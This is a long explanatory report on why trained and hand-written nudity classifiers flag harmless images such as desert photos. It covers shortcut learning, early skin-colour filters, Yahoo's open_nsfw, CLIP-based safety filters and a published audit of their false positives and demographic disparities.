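# Why Image Classifiers Mistake Sand Dunes for Nudity: Misleading Patterns in Training Data and the Limits of Known Fixes

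## The sand-dune error and the terms needed to explain it

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to a category, usually by computing a score for it. Online platforms use classifiers to filter sexual images, researchers test them on hospital X-rays, and police forces want them for sorting the pictures on seized phones. Most classifiers today learn their decision rule from examples. Developers collect images, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. A match counts as a success whatever property of the image produced it. If skin-like colour coincided with nudity in the examples, the program may respond to the colour, and it will then misclassify harmless pictures that share it.

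### The Metropolitan Police case

In December 2017 Mark Stokes, head of digital and electronics forensics at London's Metropolitan Police, told the Telegraph about an error that looks like this one. His department had handled about 53,000 devices in the previous year, and officers had to grade any indecent images on them by severity for sentencing. The force already had image recognition software that could find guns, drugs and money but struggled with nudity, according to Engadget's *London police will use AI to look for child porn* (2017). Stokes told the newspaper, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the software sometimes came up with a desert and "it thinks its an indecent image or pornography". Lots of people have deserts as screensavers, he added, and "it picks it up thinking it is skin colour".

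Every later version comes from that interview. The earliest retelling, SiliconANGLE's *AI will review child abuse images so police won't have to* (2017), is dated 18 December and places the interview on the same day. Bayle (2017), in *British police AI keeps tagging desert photos as 'nudes'*, repeated the two remarks a day later, again from the Telegraph. The agreement between these articles therefore does not corroborate what Stokes said. The phrase "sand dunes" comes from a paraphrase in PetaPixel's *UK Police Have a Porn-Spotting AI That Gets Confused by Desert Photos* (2017); Stokes spoke of deserts, and none of these accounts mentions beaches. The difference matters a little because a desert screensaver usually contains no people, while a beach photograph often contains people in swimwear, so a flag on it could be a near miss or a disagreement about what counts as nudity.

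The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. An official responsible for the work reported that the error happened repeatedly, but he gave no count or rate. The reports do not name the software (Gizmodo calls it custom) or mention any audit of it. They also leave open whether it learned to detect nudity from examples or used a hand-written colour rule of the kind programmers were already using in the 1990s. The skin-colour explanation is one official's reasonable guess, but dunes also resemble photographs of bodies in their smooth shading and curved outlines. Running the software on the same desert pictures tinted blue would have helped to separate these possibilities, but no account describes such a test. The remark about screensavers also does not imply that the software failed on many different pictures, because one popular wallpaper copied to thousands of computers would produce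 the same false alarm on each of them.

Stokes expected that a system trained with help from Silicon Valley companies could take on abuse images within two to three years. In 2019 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced an algorithm to sort such images by severity for police forces across the country in *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers*. It hoped to increase the number of images graded per hour from 200 to as many as 2,000, though officers would still have to look at them. In April 2026 London's Metropolitan Police was still "exploring" the use of AI to grade abuse images and pick out material that may show unknown victims, according to its statement *Met considers AI to quickly identify child sexual abuse victims*, which Police Professional covered on 13 April in *MPS explores use of AI to quickly identify CSA victims* (2026). The force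 was talking to several companies and running tests, and specialist officers would still make the decision. The statement gives no accuracy figures and does not mention what became of the 2017 software.

### From labelled images to a decision

To build a nudity classifier, developers gather images and label each one "nude" or "not nude". The images labelled "not nude" are called negative examples. The classifier is now usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers that start out random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the training loop in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The network produces a prediction for a training image, a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the numbers to bring the next prediction closer. The standard form of training, empirical risk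 minimization (ERM), lowers the average error over all the training images. The network is trained only on pixels and labels, without any description of what a body is or why a person chose the label.

The finished network gives each image a score. Yahoo's open_nsfw, a freely available classifier for sexual images (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"), returns a number between 0 and 1. Its documentation describes a score below 0.2 as probably safe and a score above 0.8 as very probably NSFW, but leaves the choice of threshold to the developers who install the program. The threshold is the score above which a system acts, for example by flagging the image for an officer. Lowering it catches more nude images but also flags more harmless ones. Whether a desert photo is flagged therefore depends on both its score and the threshold.

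### Core features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property that makes the label correct. For the label "nudity", it is an unclothed human body. A spurious correlation is a link between some other property and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably where the classifier is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link.

The word "spurious" can mislead here, because many of these links are real. Cows do mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues use this case to show how a natural relationship makes a shortcut possible. If most of the cow pictures in a dataset have a meadow behind the animal, a program can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, photographs of naked people do tend to contain a lot of skin colour, and a good classifier might well give it some weight. The error occurs when the classifier labels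 a picture as nudity because of its colour alone, even though no body is present.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this research, criticizes the field for mostly using its terms informally and proposes a definition in which spurious correlations give rise to shortcuts in the model. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular classifier does not use. So finding that the training images lack dunes would not by itself prove that the network relies on colour.

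Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by the tests it passes and fails. To illustrate this, they ran a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had been sorting by location. A person would sort by shape, but at least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

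From here they arrange decision rules by how far each one carries:

- A rule that fails even on the training images is no solution.
- A rule that works on the training images but fails on fresh images from the same source has overfitted, which means that it fits accidents of the particular examples.
- A rule that passes both of those tests and fails on systematically different images is a shortcut.
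- The intended rule works on the different images too.

Classifiers are usually tested by splitting one collection of images at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This catches overfitting but cannot catch a shortcut, because the pattern the shortcut relies on appears in both parts. The failure appears only under distribution shift, when the images a classifier is used on differ from those it was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high score on a dataset as proof of the ability the dataset was meant to measure.

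Their paper is a perspective article. Apart from the toy experiment, they use other people's findings to argue that many apparently separate failures of neural networks have this one cause, including that of a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals. This report uses their general account of shortcut learning, but how much of a system's error it explains has to be measured separately for each system.

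### Four groups of images

Researchers measure it by dividing the images according to both the label and the misleading property. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines a group as all samples that share a class label and a second label for the suspected property. The second label is easy to assign for a watermark, which is either present or absent. Colour has no natural dividing line, so researchers have to draw one, and the study describes its own assignments for such properties as arbitrary. The line is especially hard to draw for skin because human skin varies so widely.

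Suppose someone has drawn the line between nude and non-nude images, and an invented test set contains 1,000 images, half of them nude. Suppose also that the classifier has learned a crude shortcut and flags every image with a large skin-coloured area.

| Group | Example | Images | Flagged | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude, skin-coloured | Colour photograph of an unclothed person | 480 | 480 | 100% |
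| Nude, not skin-coloured | The same person in black and white | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Not nude, skin-coloured | Desert screensaver | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Not nude, not skin-coloured | Street at night | 480 | 0 | 100% |

The classifier gets 960 of the 1,000 images right, an accuracy of 96%, although nothing in it detects a body. Worst-group accuracy, which *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) explains is the lowest accuracy among the groups when each is measured separately, reveals this flaw. Here it is zero. Real networks are seldom this extreme, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) credits Sagawa and colleagues with showing that deep networks can reach high average accuracy through spurious features and still fail badly in the groups where the correlation does not hold.

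The measure needs some images in every group. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, which in the example would mean a collection with no deserts and no black-and-white nudes. The colour rule would then score 100%, because the two groups that could reveal its errors would be empty. The measure also covers only the property that someone has labelled. The 2026 reproducibility study examines one such property at a time, though it acknowledges that several can act together, so a table for colour would not directly measure the effect of smooth texture.

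Three further measures describe what a classifier's users experience:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the system flags. In the example it is 20 out of 500, or 4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the target category, here 480 out of 500, or 96%.
- The base rate is the share of all incoming images that belong to the target category, here 50%.

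Nude pictures rarely make up half of those on a seized phone. Suppose a phone holds 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are nude, and skin-like colour is as common within each label as before. The colour rule now flags 96 of the nude pictures and 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The false positive rate is still 4%, but precision has dropped from 96% to about 20%, only because the base rate fell to 1%. If the owner also has many desert photos, so that 10% of the harmless pictures are skin-coloured instead of 4%, the rule flags 990 harmless pictures. The false positive rate rises to 10%, and precision falls to about 9%. Both changes are distribution shifts. The lower base rate would reduce the precision of any imperfect classifier, whereas the extra desert photos reduce it only because the rule relies on colour.

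### Errors that have other causes

Some wrong flags come from an unclear policy. People disagree about whether a painting, a medical photograph or a news picture counts as unacceptable nudity, and the labels reflect that disagreement. Yahoo limited the classifier it released to pornography because, as Digital Trends quotes the company, "what may be objectionable in one context can be suitable in another". Policy was also at fault when Facebook removed the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm, a case Gizmodo recalls in its article on the London software. A nudity classifier that flagged the picture would have been correct, since the girl is naked, but the rule about what to take down was wrong. The sand-dune error has a different cause, because no reasonable policy would treat an empty desert as indecent.

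Other errors occur when somebody alters an image to deceive the network. Researchers can flip a network's answer with a change too slight for a person to see. Geirhos and colleagues hold that such adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, since the alteration works on patterns that the network uses and people do not. They differ from the sand-dune error because they involve an opponent who searches for a weakness and can search again after a repair, whereas people who install a desert wallpaper are presumably not trying to deceive the police.

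Other mistakes are random, meaning that the misclassified images share no common property. If the 96% classifier in the table made its errors at random, it would be roughly 96% accurate on each group and would flag about one of the 20 deserts. The colour rule has the same average accuracy but flags all 20. Telling these situations apart takes a fair number of images. When Gizmodo tested an app for finding explicit pictures on a phone, the app flagged a dog, a doughnut and a fully clothed Grace Kelly. Skin tones could explain all three mistakes, but three pictures are too few to confirm it.

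Stokes described deserts as a recurring kind of false alarm, which makes random error less likely, and neither policy nor deception explains the mistakes well. The most likely explanation is a shortcut, or a hand-written rule with the same weakness. Colour is the obvious candidate for the property that misled the software, though there is no record of anyone testing this.

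## How early skin-colour filters came to flag deserts

Colour is known to contribute to the error in one older detector. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) described a program that looked for large areas of skin-like colour in a photograph and then checked whether those areas could form a body. *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (Forsyth and Fleck, 1999) reported a larger test and listed desert sand among the materials the program mistook for skin. Fleck and Forsyth wrote the program's rules by hand and published them in enough detail to calculate how it treats any given colour.

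The researchers wanted to judge a picture by its content because commercial filters of the time relied on its source or the words around it. One of these filters had blocked the White House children's page.

### The colour and texture tests

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. All three fall when the light dims, so a fixed range for each would miss skin in shadow. The program therefore compares the three numbers with one another. It first subtracts an estimate of what the camera records in total darkness, and then converts each number x to a logarithmic scale:

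L(x) = 105 × log₁₀(x + 1 + n)

Here n is a random number between 0 and 1, which prevents bands of false colour in dark areas. Two differences, called log-opponent values, then describe the colour:

Rg = L(R) − L(G)

By = L(B) − [L(G) + L(R)] / 2

Rg increases as red exceeds green by more, and By becomes more negative as the pixel turns yellower. Each colour can be plotted as a point on a graph, with By on the horizontal axis and Rg on the vertical. Hue is the point's angle around the centre, and saturation is its distance from the centre. A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so it sits at the centre with zero saturation. The filter therefore cannot find a nude in a black-and-white photograph.

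The exact limits appear on a web page by Fleck and Forsyth, *Naked People Skin Filter*. Skin owes its colour to blood, which is red, and to melanin, which is yellow and brown. More melanin makes skin both yellower and more saturated, so the acceptable hues have to shift as saturation rises. The filter approximates this with two overlapping ranges and accepts a pixel that falls in either:

- hue between 110 and 150 degrees, with saturation between 20 and 60
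- hue between 130 and 170 degrees, with saturation between 30 and 130

The pixel must also lie in a smooth area. The program calculates the difference between each pixel's brightness and the median brightness around it, then takes the median of those differences over a slightly wider area. It rejects the pixel if the result exceeds 5, which is a difference of about 12% because brightness is also on the logarithmic scale.

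Highlights on skin are nearly white, so they fail the colour test and leave holes in the detected skin. In images of about 128 by 192 pixels, the program fills these holes by marking every pixel for which at least one eighth of the pixels within a 24-pixel radius passed the test. If the marked area covers at least 30% of the image, the image qualifies for shape analysis. A more lenient colour test, with no texture limit, removes marked pixels that look nothing like skin, but only after this area check. Fleck and Forsyth attribute this order to "historical reasons" and suggest that a new version should remove these pixels before measuring the area.

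### Two colours of sand

Two invented pixels show how close sand comes to the limits. The calculation assumes that the camera's dark reading and the random number n are zero.

| | Orange sand | Paler sand |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 210, 145, 95 | 210, 170, 125 |
| Rg | 16.8 | 9.6 |
| By | −27.5 | −18.7 |
| Hue | 148.6° | 152.9° |
| Saturation | 32.2 | 21.0 |
| Strict colour test | passes | fails |
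| Lenient colour test | passes | passes |

The orange pixel falls inside both ranges. It still does in shade, where half the brightness (105, 73, 48) gives a hue of 148.7 degrees and a saturation of 31.6. The paler pixel narrowly misses both, because its hue is three degrees too yellow for the first range and its saturation is too low for the second.

The paler sand can still count towards the 30%. Where orange sand makes up an eighth of the surroundings, the step that repairs highlights also marks the pale sand, and the lenient test later does not remove it. In principle, evenly spread orange patches covering only about an eighth of a picture could make nearly all of it pass the colour filter.

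The texture test does little to exclude smooth dunes. In an image of 128 by 192 pixels, the grains are too small to see and brightness changes gradually across a slope, so each pixel differs little from its neighbours. Even the sharp line between a sunlit and a shaded face adds little measured texture, because a median filter preserves clean edges. Strongly lit ripples could fail the test if they were wide enough to remain visible after the image is shrunk.

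The 30% rule keeps the colour filter from flagging many harmless pictures of people. The filter did not flag 50 of 58 control photographs of faces and clothed people, mainly because the faces took up too little of the frame. The rule doesn't exclude deserts in the same way, because sand can fill most of a landscape. Forsyth and Fleck observe that the subjects of pornographic pictures also usually occupy most of the image.

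### How a ridge can pass for a limb

Forsyth and Fleck knew that colour was too weak a test. The shape analysis, which they call the grouper, treats a body as a set of roughly cylindrical parts joined in ways that a skeleton allows. It finds edges inside the skin-coloured areas and looks for nearly parallel pairs, each of which outlines a strip, or "ribbon". The strip must be fairly straight and even in width, contain mostly skin-coloured pixels, and have similar shading from one cross-section to the next.

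The program merges matching strips into body segments and joins two segments into a limb if their widths are similar and their ends can meet. It sets no limit on the angle between them, since elbows and knees bend. It then tries to build larger structures. Two limbs, or a limb and a segment, can form a girdle, the region around the hips or shoulders, if a line about twice a limb's width can connect them. Two thighs and a trunk about twice as wide can form another structure. The program rejects some arrangements, such as limbs that cross. In its main setting, it reports a nude if it can build any one of these structures.

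A distant dune ridge can meet the early conditions. It is a long strip with two roughly parallel edges, one at the crest, where light meets shadow, and one at the foot of the slope. Its colour is skin-like throughout, and its shading changes little along its length. Two ridges of similar width that run towards each other would resemble a bent limb, and a third could complete a girdle.

Forsyth and Fleck trace this sequence for pictures of desserts, though not for pictures of deserts. The texture test detects fine variation but misses the coarser pattern of a cake or a tart. That pattern contains so many edges that the program will almost certainly find a limb or a girdle among them. They report that parallel edges in industrial scenes cause the same confusion.

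### What the shape test gained and lost

The larger test used 565 nudes, mostly from the internet, and 4,289 control images without nudity. The controls included 1,241 images of landscapes, animals and industrial sites from a California state water agency, and about 2,900 images from the Corel library of stock photographs.

| Stage | Nudes flagged | Controls flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
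| Colour and texture filter alone | 448 (79.3%) | 485 (11.3%) | 48% |
| Filter followed by grouper | 241 (42.7%) | 182 (4.2%) | 57% |

The grouper removed 303 of the 485 false alarms, or 62%. It also discarded 207 of the 448 nudes that the colour filter had found, or 46%. Many of these were close-ups without visible arms or legs, or side views it had no rule for. A looser setting that accepted a single limb found 56% of the nudes and flagged 6.7% of the controls.

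Shape therefore added a little information that colour lacked. Precision was higher in this test than it would be in most uses, because nudes made up almost 12% of the images. On the phone from the earlier example, with 100 nudes among 10,000 pictures, the colour filter would flag about 79 nudes and 1,120 harmless pictures at these rates. Adding the grouper would reduce those figures to about 43 nudes and 420 harmless pictures, and would raise precision only from about 7% to 9%.

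The false-alarm rate also varied widely around the 4.2% average, depending on the kind of picture. Corel sold its photographs on themed discs, and Forsyth and Fleck list the discs that produced the most false alarms, based on a sample of 20 pictures from each. The program flagged 60% of the desserts and 40% of the pictures from each of the Colorado plateau, caverns and cuisine discs. The rate was 35% for barbecue and salads, 25% for autumn colours and 15% for images of Egypt. The test also included a disc of beaches, but it is not among those at 15% or above. Twenty pictures are too few for an exact rate, but at the average rate one would expect about one false alarm in each sample, and the Colorado plateau sample had eight.

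According to Forsyth and Fleck, the program makes these errors because the pictures show things with the two properties it measures, skin-like colours and elongated, limb-like structures. They expected a more sophisticated grouper to eliminate the errors. They were less hopeful about the colour filter alone, writing that it "cannot yield a useful tool on its own" because of its false positives.

The researchers discovered the desert problem by testing on more kinds of picture. The first test, in *Finding Naked People*, used 138 nudes and 1,401 controls, with no Corel photographs. The colour filter flagged 7.4% of the controls, and Fleck and colleagues named wood and the skin or fur of animals as the materials that confused it. Forsyth and Fleck added desert sand, rock and food to the list in *Identifying nude pictures*, which reported the test that included the Corel discs. The 4.2% figure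 likewise depends on this mixture of pictures.

The evidence on human skin is weaker. Most of the people in the nude test images were white. Forsyth and Fleck say that the filter appears to work equally well for all races, but they base this on the small set of face photographs. The filter as a whole rejected most of those photographs for size.

### Learning the colour limits from photographs

Michael Jones and James Rehg, at a research laboratory of the computer maker Compaq, replaced the hand-written limits with counting. For *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection* (1998) they took 13,640 photographs from the web, outlined the skin by hand in 4,675 of them, and used the other 8,965 as examples without skin. This gave them nearly a billion labelled pixels. They divided the range of possible colours into small bins and counted how often each bin occurred among skin pixels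 and among the others. Their rule calls a colour skin if

P(colour | skin) / P(colour | not skin) ≥ Θ

The numerator is the share of all skin pixels that have this colour, and the denominator is the share of all other pixels that have it. The threshold Θ depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. At one setting, the rule found 80% of skin pixels and wrongly marked 8.5% of other pixels as skin. At another, it found 90% and wrongly marked 14.2%.

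This rule does not exclude sand. Jones and Rehg also published a compact version of their colour counts, built from overlapping bell curves and slightly less accurate than the bins. One of its sixteen skin curves is centred near (214, 136, 87), close to the orange sand in the example. The published numbers imply that the orange sand is about 39 times as common among skin pixels as among other pixels, and the paler sand about 15 times. In the 1998 report's illustrations, a colour needed a ratio of only about 7 to count as skin, so the pale sand that narrowly failed the hand-written test easily passes this one.

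These ratios depend on which photographs Jones and Rehg collected. About half of the web photographs they sampled contained people, and evidently few of the others contained much of this orange. Adding enough desert pictures to the examples without skin would lower the ratio. The colour would have to become between five and six times as common in those examples before the rule stopped classifying it as skin, and the rule would then also reject real skin of the same colour. Of the colours that occurred as skin in Jones and Rehg's data, 97% also occurred in things other than skin. They point out that a classifier cannot reliably separate skin from non-skin when a colour is about equally frequent in both, and that using a different colour system does not help. They suspected that they were near the limit of what the colour of a single pixel can reveal.

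The designers used a small neural network to judge whole pictures, and fed it seven numbers. Five summarised the colour results, such as the share of skin pixels and the size of the largest patch. The other two were the image's height and width, which they added because pornographic pictures often have a shape that frames a standing or reclining figure. The designers were knowingly using a spurious correlation, since a picture's proportions cannot make it pornographic.

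The network found 85.8% of the pornographic images in a new collection and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 4.2%, the same as that of Forsyth and Fleck's full program, Jones and Rehg's system found 75% of pornographic images, compared with 42.7% for the earlier program. They caution that the two systems were tested on different images. This difference is important because the Corel discs held many of the pictures that are hardest for a colour rule to classify. Their system's most common false alarm was a close-up of a face, and at the pixel level it had trouble with wood and copper-coloured metal. A simple filter that looked for listed words on the web page found 84.9% of the pornographic images, almost matching the network's 85.8%, with only 1.1% false positives.

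### Forsyth's account of the errors

In March 2001 Forsyth described the program at a workshop on protecting children online. His talk appeared as the chapter *Categorization of Images* in the National Research Council's *Technical, Business, and Legal Dimensions of Protecting Children from Pornography* (2002). Forsyth (2002) lists deserts, the Colorado plateau, cuisine, barbecue, salads, fruit and autumn colours among the pictures that the program sometimes misclassified as pornography. The transcript also lists "cabins", probably a mishearing of the "caverns" in the program's published results. Forsyth said that the program often identified pies as torsos and was slightly better at finding puddings than naked people. The published results also show a higher rate for desserts, with the program flagging 60% of them and 43% of nudes.

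Forsyth was more worried that such errors come in clusters. Blocking a website only when the program flags several of its pictures reduces false alarms if the errors are independent of one another. But the pictures on a page of dessert recipes all share the property that misleads the program, so each added picture makes the page more likely to be blocked. He saw "no reason to believe that computer vision technology will eliminate" this problem, which he expected to take different forms in different programs. Because his doubt concerns errors with a common cause, it would also apply to a detector that had never used colour.

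Forsyth expected face detection to help, and thought a test for whether a picture might contain naked people was "almost certainly manageable". But he thought most practical systems would keep a person involved, such as a parent who looks at what the filter has caught. That person will stop looking if each week's folder holds 1,500 pictures of apple pies. Forsyth doubted that Jones and Rehg had tested on as many pictures of puddings and deserts as he had, and considered a false positive rate of 8% unacceptable for most purposes.

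### Who chooses the misleading feature

Skin-colour rules remained in use long after this. *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016) surveys many of them and criticises their false positives on swimwear and sports pictures, which show real skin but no nudity. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) still proposed a new colour rule and reported 97% accuracy on 435 nude and 345 other images. We can't tell much from that overall figure about how the rule handles deserts, for the same reason that the first test of Fleck and Forsyth's program did not expose the desert problem.

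By then most researchers had moved to neural networks that work from the image itself. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) describes this as a change from measuring skin colour to "automatic feature extraction". Fleck and Forsyth and Jones and Rehg had all chosen colour as the feature, though Fleck and Forsyth wrote its limits themselves while Jones and Rehg derived them from photographs. When a network is trained on whole images, the training determines both which features count and how much weight each one gets.

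The error is easier to trace in Fleck and Forsyth's filter than in a trained network. With a few lines of arithmetic, a programmer can work out that the filter will accept orange sand as skin, see which number to change, and estimate how much real skin the changed filter would miss. A trained network may rely on the same colour without anyone having chosen it, and no line of its code would show this.

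## How trained nudity classifiers work and what audits of them found

The developers of trained nudity classifiers seldom publish their training images, so outsiders can rarely check which patterns those images shared. But they can run a released classifier on pictures of their own choosing and count its mistakes. Researchers have audited three designs this way. In one, the whole network learns from examples of nudity. In another, only a small part at the end does, and in the third, no part does.

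### A network trained on whole images

Yahoo's open_nsfw is an early public example of the first design. When Mahadeokar and Pesavento announced its release for Yahoo in September 2016, they knew of no earlier open-source model for the task. Open_nsfw is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image in many layers. The first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

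Yahoo's engineers first trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They then replaced the last layer, which had one output per category, with one that had two outputs, for NSFW and safe images. Finally, they trained the network further on pictures that editors had labelled as pornographic or safe, a step called fine-tuning. All the layers could still change during this step, but the new last layer learned five times as fast as the others. Mahadeokar and Pesavento compared several networks and found that those with better results on ImageNet also tended to be better at detecting pornography.

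If a is the NSFW output and b the safe output, the final score is

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

The score depends only on the difference between the two outputs. For example, if both outputs equal 2, the score is 0.5. If the safe output rises to 5 while the other stays at 2, the score falls to about 0.05. A picture can therefore score low because little in it resembles pornography, or because much of it resembles the safe training pictures. An unusual harmless picture may not resemble those training pictures enough to lower its score.

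In this design, the classifier can learn a shortcut from any property that separates the two sets of training pictures. During training, the engineers shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random square of 224 by 224, mirrored some and changed the scale. These changes discourage rules that depend on exact position or size, but they don't affect colour, so they would not discourage a rule based on skin-like colour. Yahoo declined to release the training images "due to the nature of the data" (The Register, 2016), so nobody outside the company can count how many of the safe ones show deserts.

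### Pictures synthesised from open_nsfw

A month after the release, according to Active Archives' *NSFW “dreams”*, the doctoral researcher Gabriel Goh published *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, with pictures he had generated using the classifier. He used a second network that turns a list of numbers into a natural-looking image, and adjusted the numbers step by step to raise the image's open_nsfw score. The results were clearly pornographic. When he lowered the score instead, he got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery.

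Goh attributed the scenery to the negative examples in Yahoo's training set. He interpreted the safe output as responding to landscapes. That is a reasonable rule of thumb because little pornography has rolling hills in the background, but it is still a shortcut, since a landscape does not make a picture safe.

He then added a third network, which recognises types of scene, and searched for pictures that satisfied both it and open_nsfw. He showed five safe and five NSFW results for each scene. The safe beaches scored between 0.007 and 0.04. The safe deserts scored 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and no safe picture of any other scene scored above 0.4. Under Yahoo's guidance for reading the scores, only two of the five safe deserts would count as probably safe, and one as very probably pornographic.

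These deserts are weak evidence for the London anecdote. Goh chose his favourite results, so the five pictures are not a fair sample. The generator may also have added body-like shapes to the dunes, as it did in the pictures made to score high, where Goh found the sexual content "hidden in plain sight". Colour alone is a poor explanation for the scores, because his safe canyons probably had similar colours but scored no higher than 0.02.

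Artists later used the same weakness on purpose. Artnome (2018) describes abstract works by Tom White that a neural network classifies as adult content but a person finds innocuous. White started from adult images, so his works do not show how often a network makes this mistake on ordinary pictures.

### Two designs built on CLIP

The other two designs start from CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns images and texts into embeddings. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures so that a picture's embedding would lie closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. A developer can then work with a picture's embedding instead of its pixels.

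In the second design, a small classifier takes the embedding and returns a score between 0 and 1. LAION, an organisation that publishes very large image collections, trained one on roughly 242,000 labelled images from its LAION-5B collection. Training changed only the classifier's three layers and left CLIP fixed. LAION offered the classifier to people who wanted to filter LAION-5B themselves, but did not use it to filter the collection. NVIDIA's documentation page *NSFW Classifier* still presents it as part of a toolkit for preparing training data.

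A small classifier that uses CLIP embeddings can learn shortcuts from both CLIP and its own training examples. If web captions often describe women in sexual terms, CLIP may give harmless pictures of women embeddings close to those of pornography. The classifier can also learn any other pattern that separates its own examples. Better examples may correct this second problem, but they cannot restore information that CLIP has left out of the embedding.

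The third design involves no training on nudity. Its developers wrote down 17 forbidden concepts, converted each into a text embedding with CLIP, and set a threshold. The program measures how closely the image embedding u points in the same direction as each concept embedding v:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the image is similar enough to any of the concepts, the program flags it. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with such a filter, which replaced each flagged picture with a black one. *UnsafeBench* (2024) counted this filter among the common image safety classifiers.

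The program's shortcuts come from CLIP and from the choice of concepts. Its developers also gave it no negative examples, which are harmless objects marked as safe. They have not disclosed the 17 concepts, so it is hard to predict which objects will resemble one of them.

### An audit on photographs without nudity

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested one classifier of each design. The convolutional network, which they call NSFW-CNN, sorts pictures into five categories, and they counted a picture as flagged if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. They used the same threshold for LAION's classifier (CLIP-classifier) and kept the default threshold for the Stable Diffusion filter (CLIP-distance).

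Leu and colleagues ran the three classifiers on photographs of people from two datasets. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains pictures collected automatically from the web, and MSCOCO contains pictures in which people labelled the objects by hand. Annotators for earlier studies had labelled the people in both sets by apparent gender and skin tone, and those in GCC also by apparent age. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label. As a control, they drew 11,685 pictures at random from PASS, a collection made to contain no people. They treated every picture in all three sets as safe, so each flag counted as a false positive.

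| Pictures | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no people (11,685) | 0.09% | 0.01% | 1.12% |
| MSCOCO, men (8,017) | 0.24% | 0.80% | 1.23% |
| MSCOCO, women (3,611) | 0.83% | 5.12% | 1.25% |
| GCC, men (7,069) | 0.21% | 0.66% | 4.11% |
| GCC, women (4,037) | 1.25% | 18.53% | 5.55% |

CLIP-classifier flagged almost one in five GCC pictures of women, about 28 times its rate for men. On MSCOCO, its rate for women was about six times its rate for men. CLIP-distance's rates for women and men differed little on GCC and negligibly on MSCOCO.

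Some of the GCC gap may arise because web pictures of women show more swimwear or underwear than those of men, and Leu and colleagues acknowledge that GCC may contain more pictures that resemble NSFW content. But when they looked through the flagged pictures, they found that most of the women were playing sports, eating, posing for a camera or doing something equally ordinary. Among the few flagged men, a considerable share looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms. The gap on MSCOCO is harder to attribute to web pictures of people in swimwear or underwear.

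All three classifiers in the audit flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. On GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people (20 of 1,048 pictures). A difference in the share of women between the two groups could account for part of the gap, and the audit has no table combining skin tone with gender that would allow a check. Leu and colleagues themselves advise caution about the result.

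### Mistakes in the published figures

The printed table lists a false positive rate of 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on the control pictures, but the count beside it is 10 flagged pictures, and 10 out of 11,685 is 0.086%. The next column lists 0.086 as the classifier's average score, so the two values may be swapped.

NSFW-CNN's false positive rate on MSCOCO was about five times its corrected rate on the control set, although Leu and colleagues write that the two rates were similar. The classifier flagged 49 MSCOCO images, or 0.42% (the table prints 0.396%). It, too, made more mistakes on pictures with people than on pictures without them.

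The gender figures for GCC are also slightly inconsistent. The rates for women and men imply that CLIP-classifier flagged about 795 pictures, but the paper's total is 834. Even if the missing 39 all showed men, the rate for men would rise only to about 1.2%, so the gap between women and men would remain very large. On MSCOCO, the gender rates match the totals.

The paper's results on age are inconsistent. According to the text, CLIP-classifier had its highest error rate on children, and CLIP-distance had its highest on people aged 15 to 29. The table shows the reverse, with CLIP-classifier flagging 12.3% of young people and 1.2% of children, and CLIP-distance flagging 6.8% and 9.1%. The conclusion adds that children had the highest error rate with two of the classifiers and the second highest with the third, but in the table they rank third with CLIP-classifier, behind adults. Under either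 version, the claim that errors are more common among the young holds for people under 30 as a group. It is unclear which classifier does worst on children, though the table's overall rates fit its own labels a little better. Many of the flagged children were babies who were undressed or wearing only nappies, and a strict policy might treat some of those pictures as nudity.

### Where in the picture the errors came from

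Leu and colleagues also made heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a score. For NSFW-CNN, they found recurring themes of women's faces, hands, and people eating. They could not tell whether the network had learned to associate open mouths with sex or to respond to close-ups of faces, which tend to contain a lot of skin.

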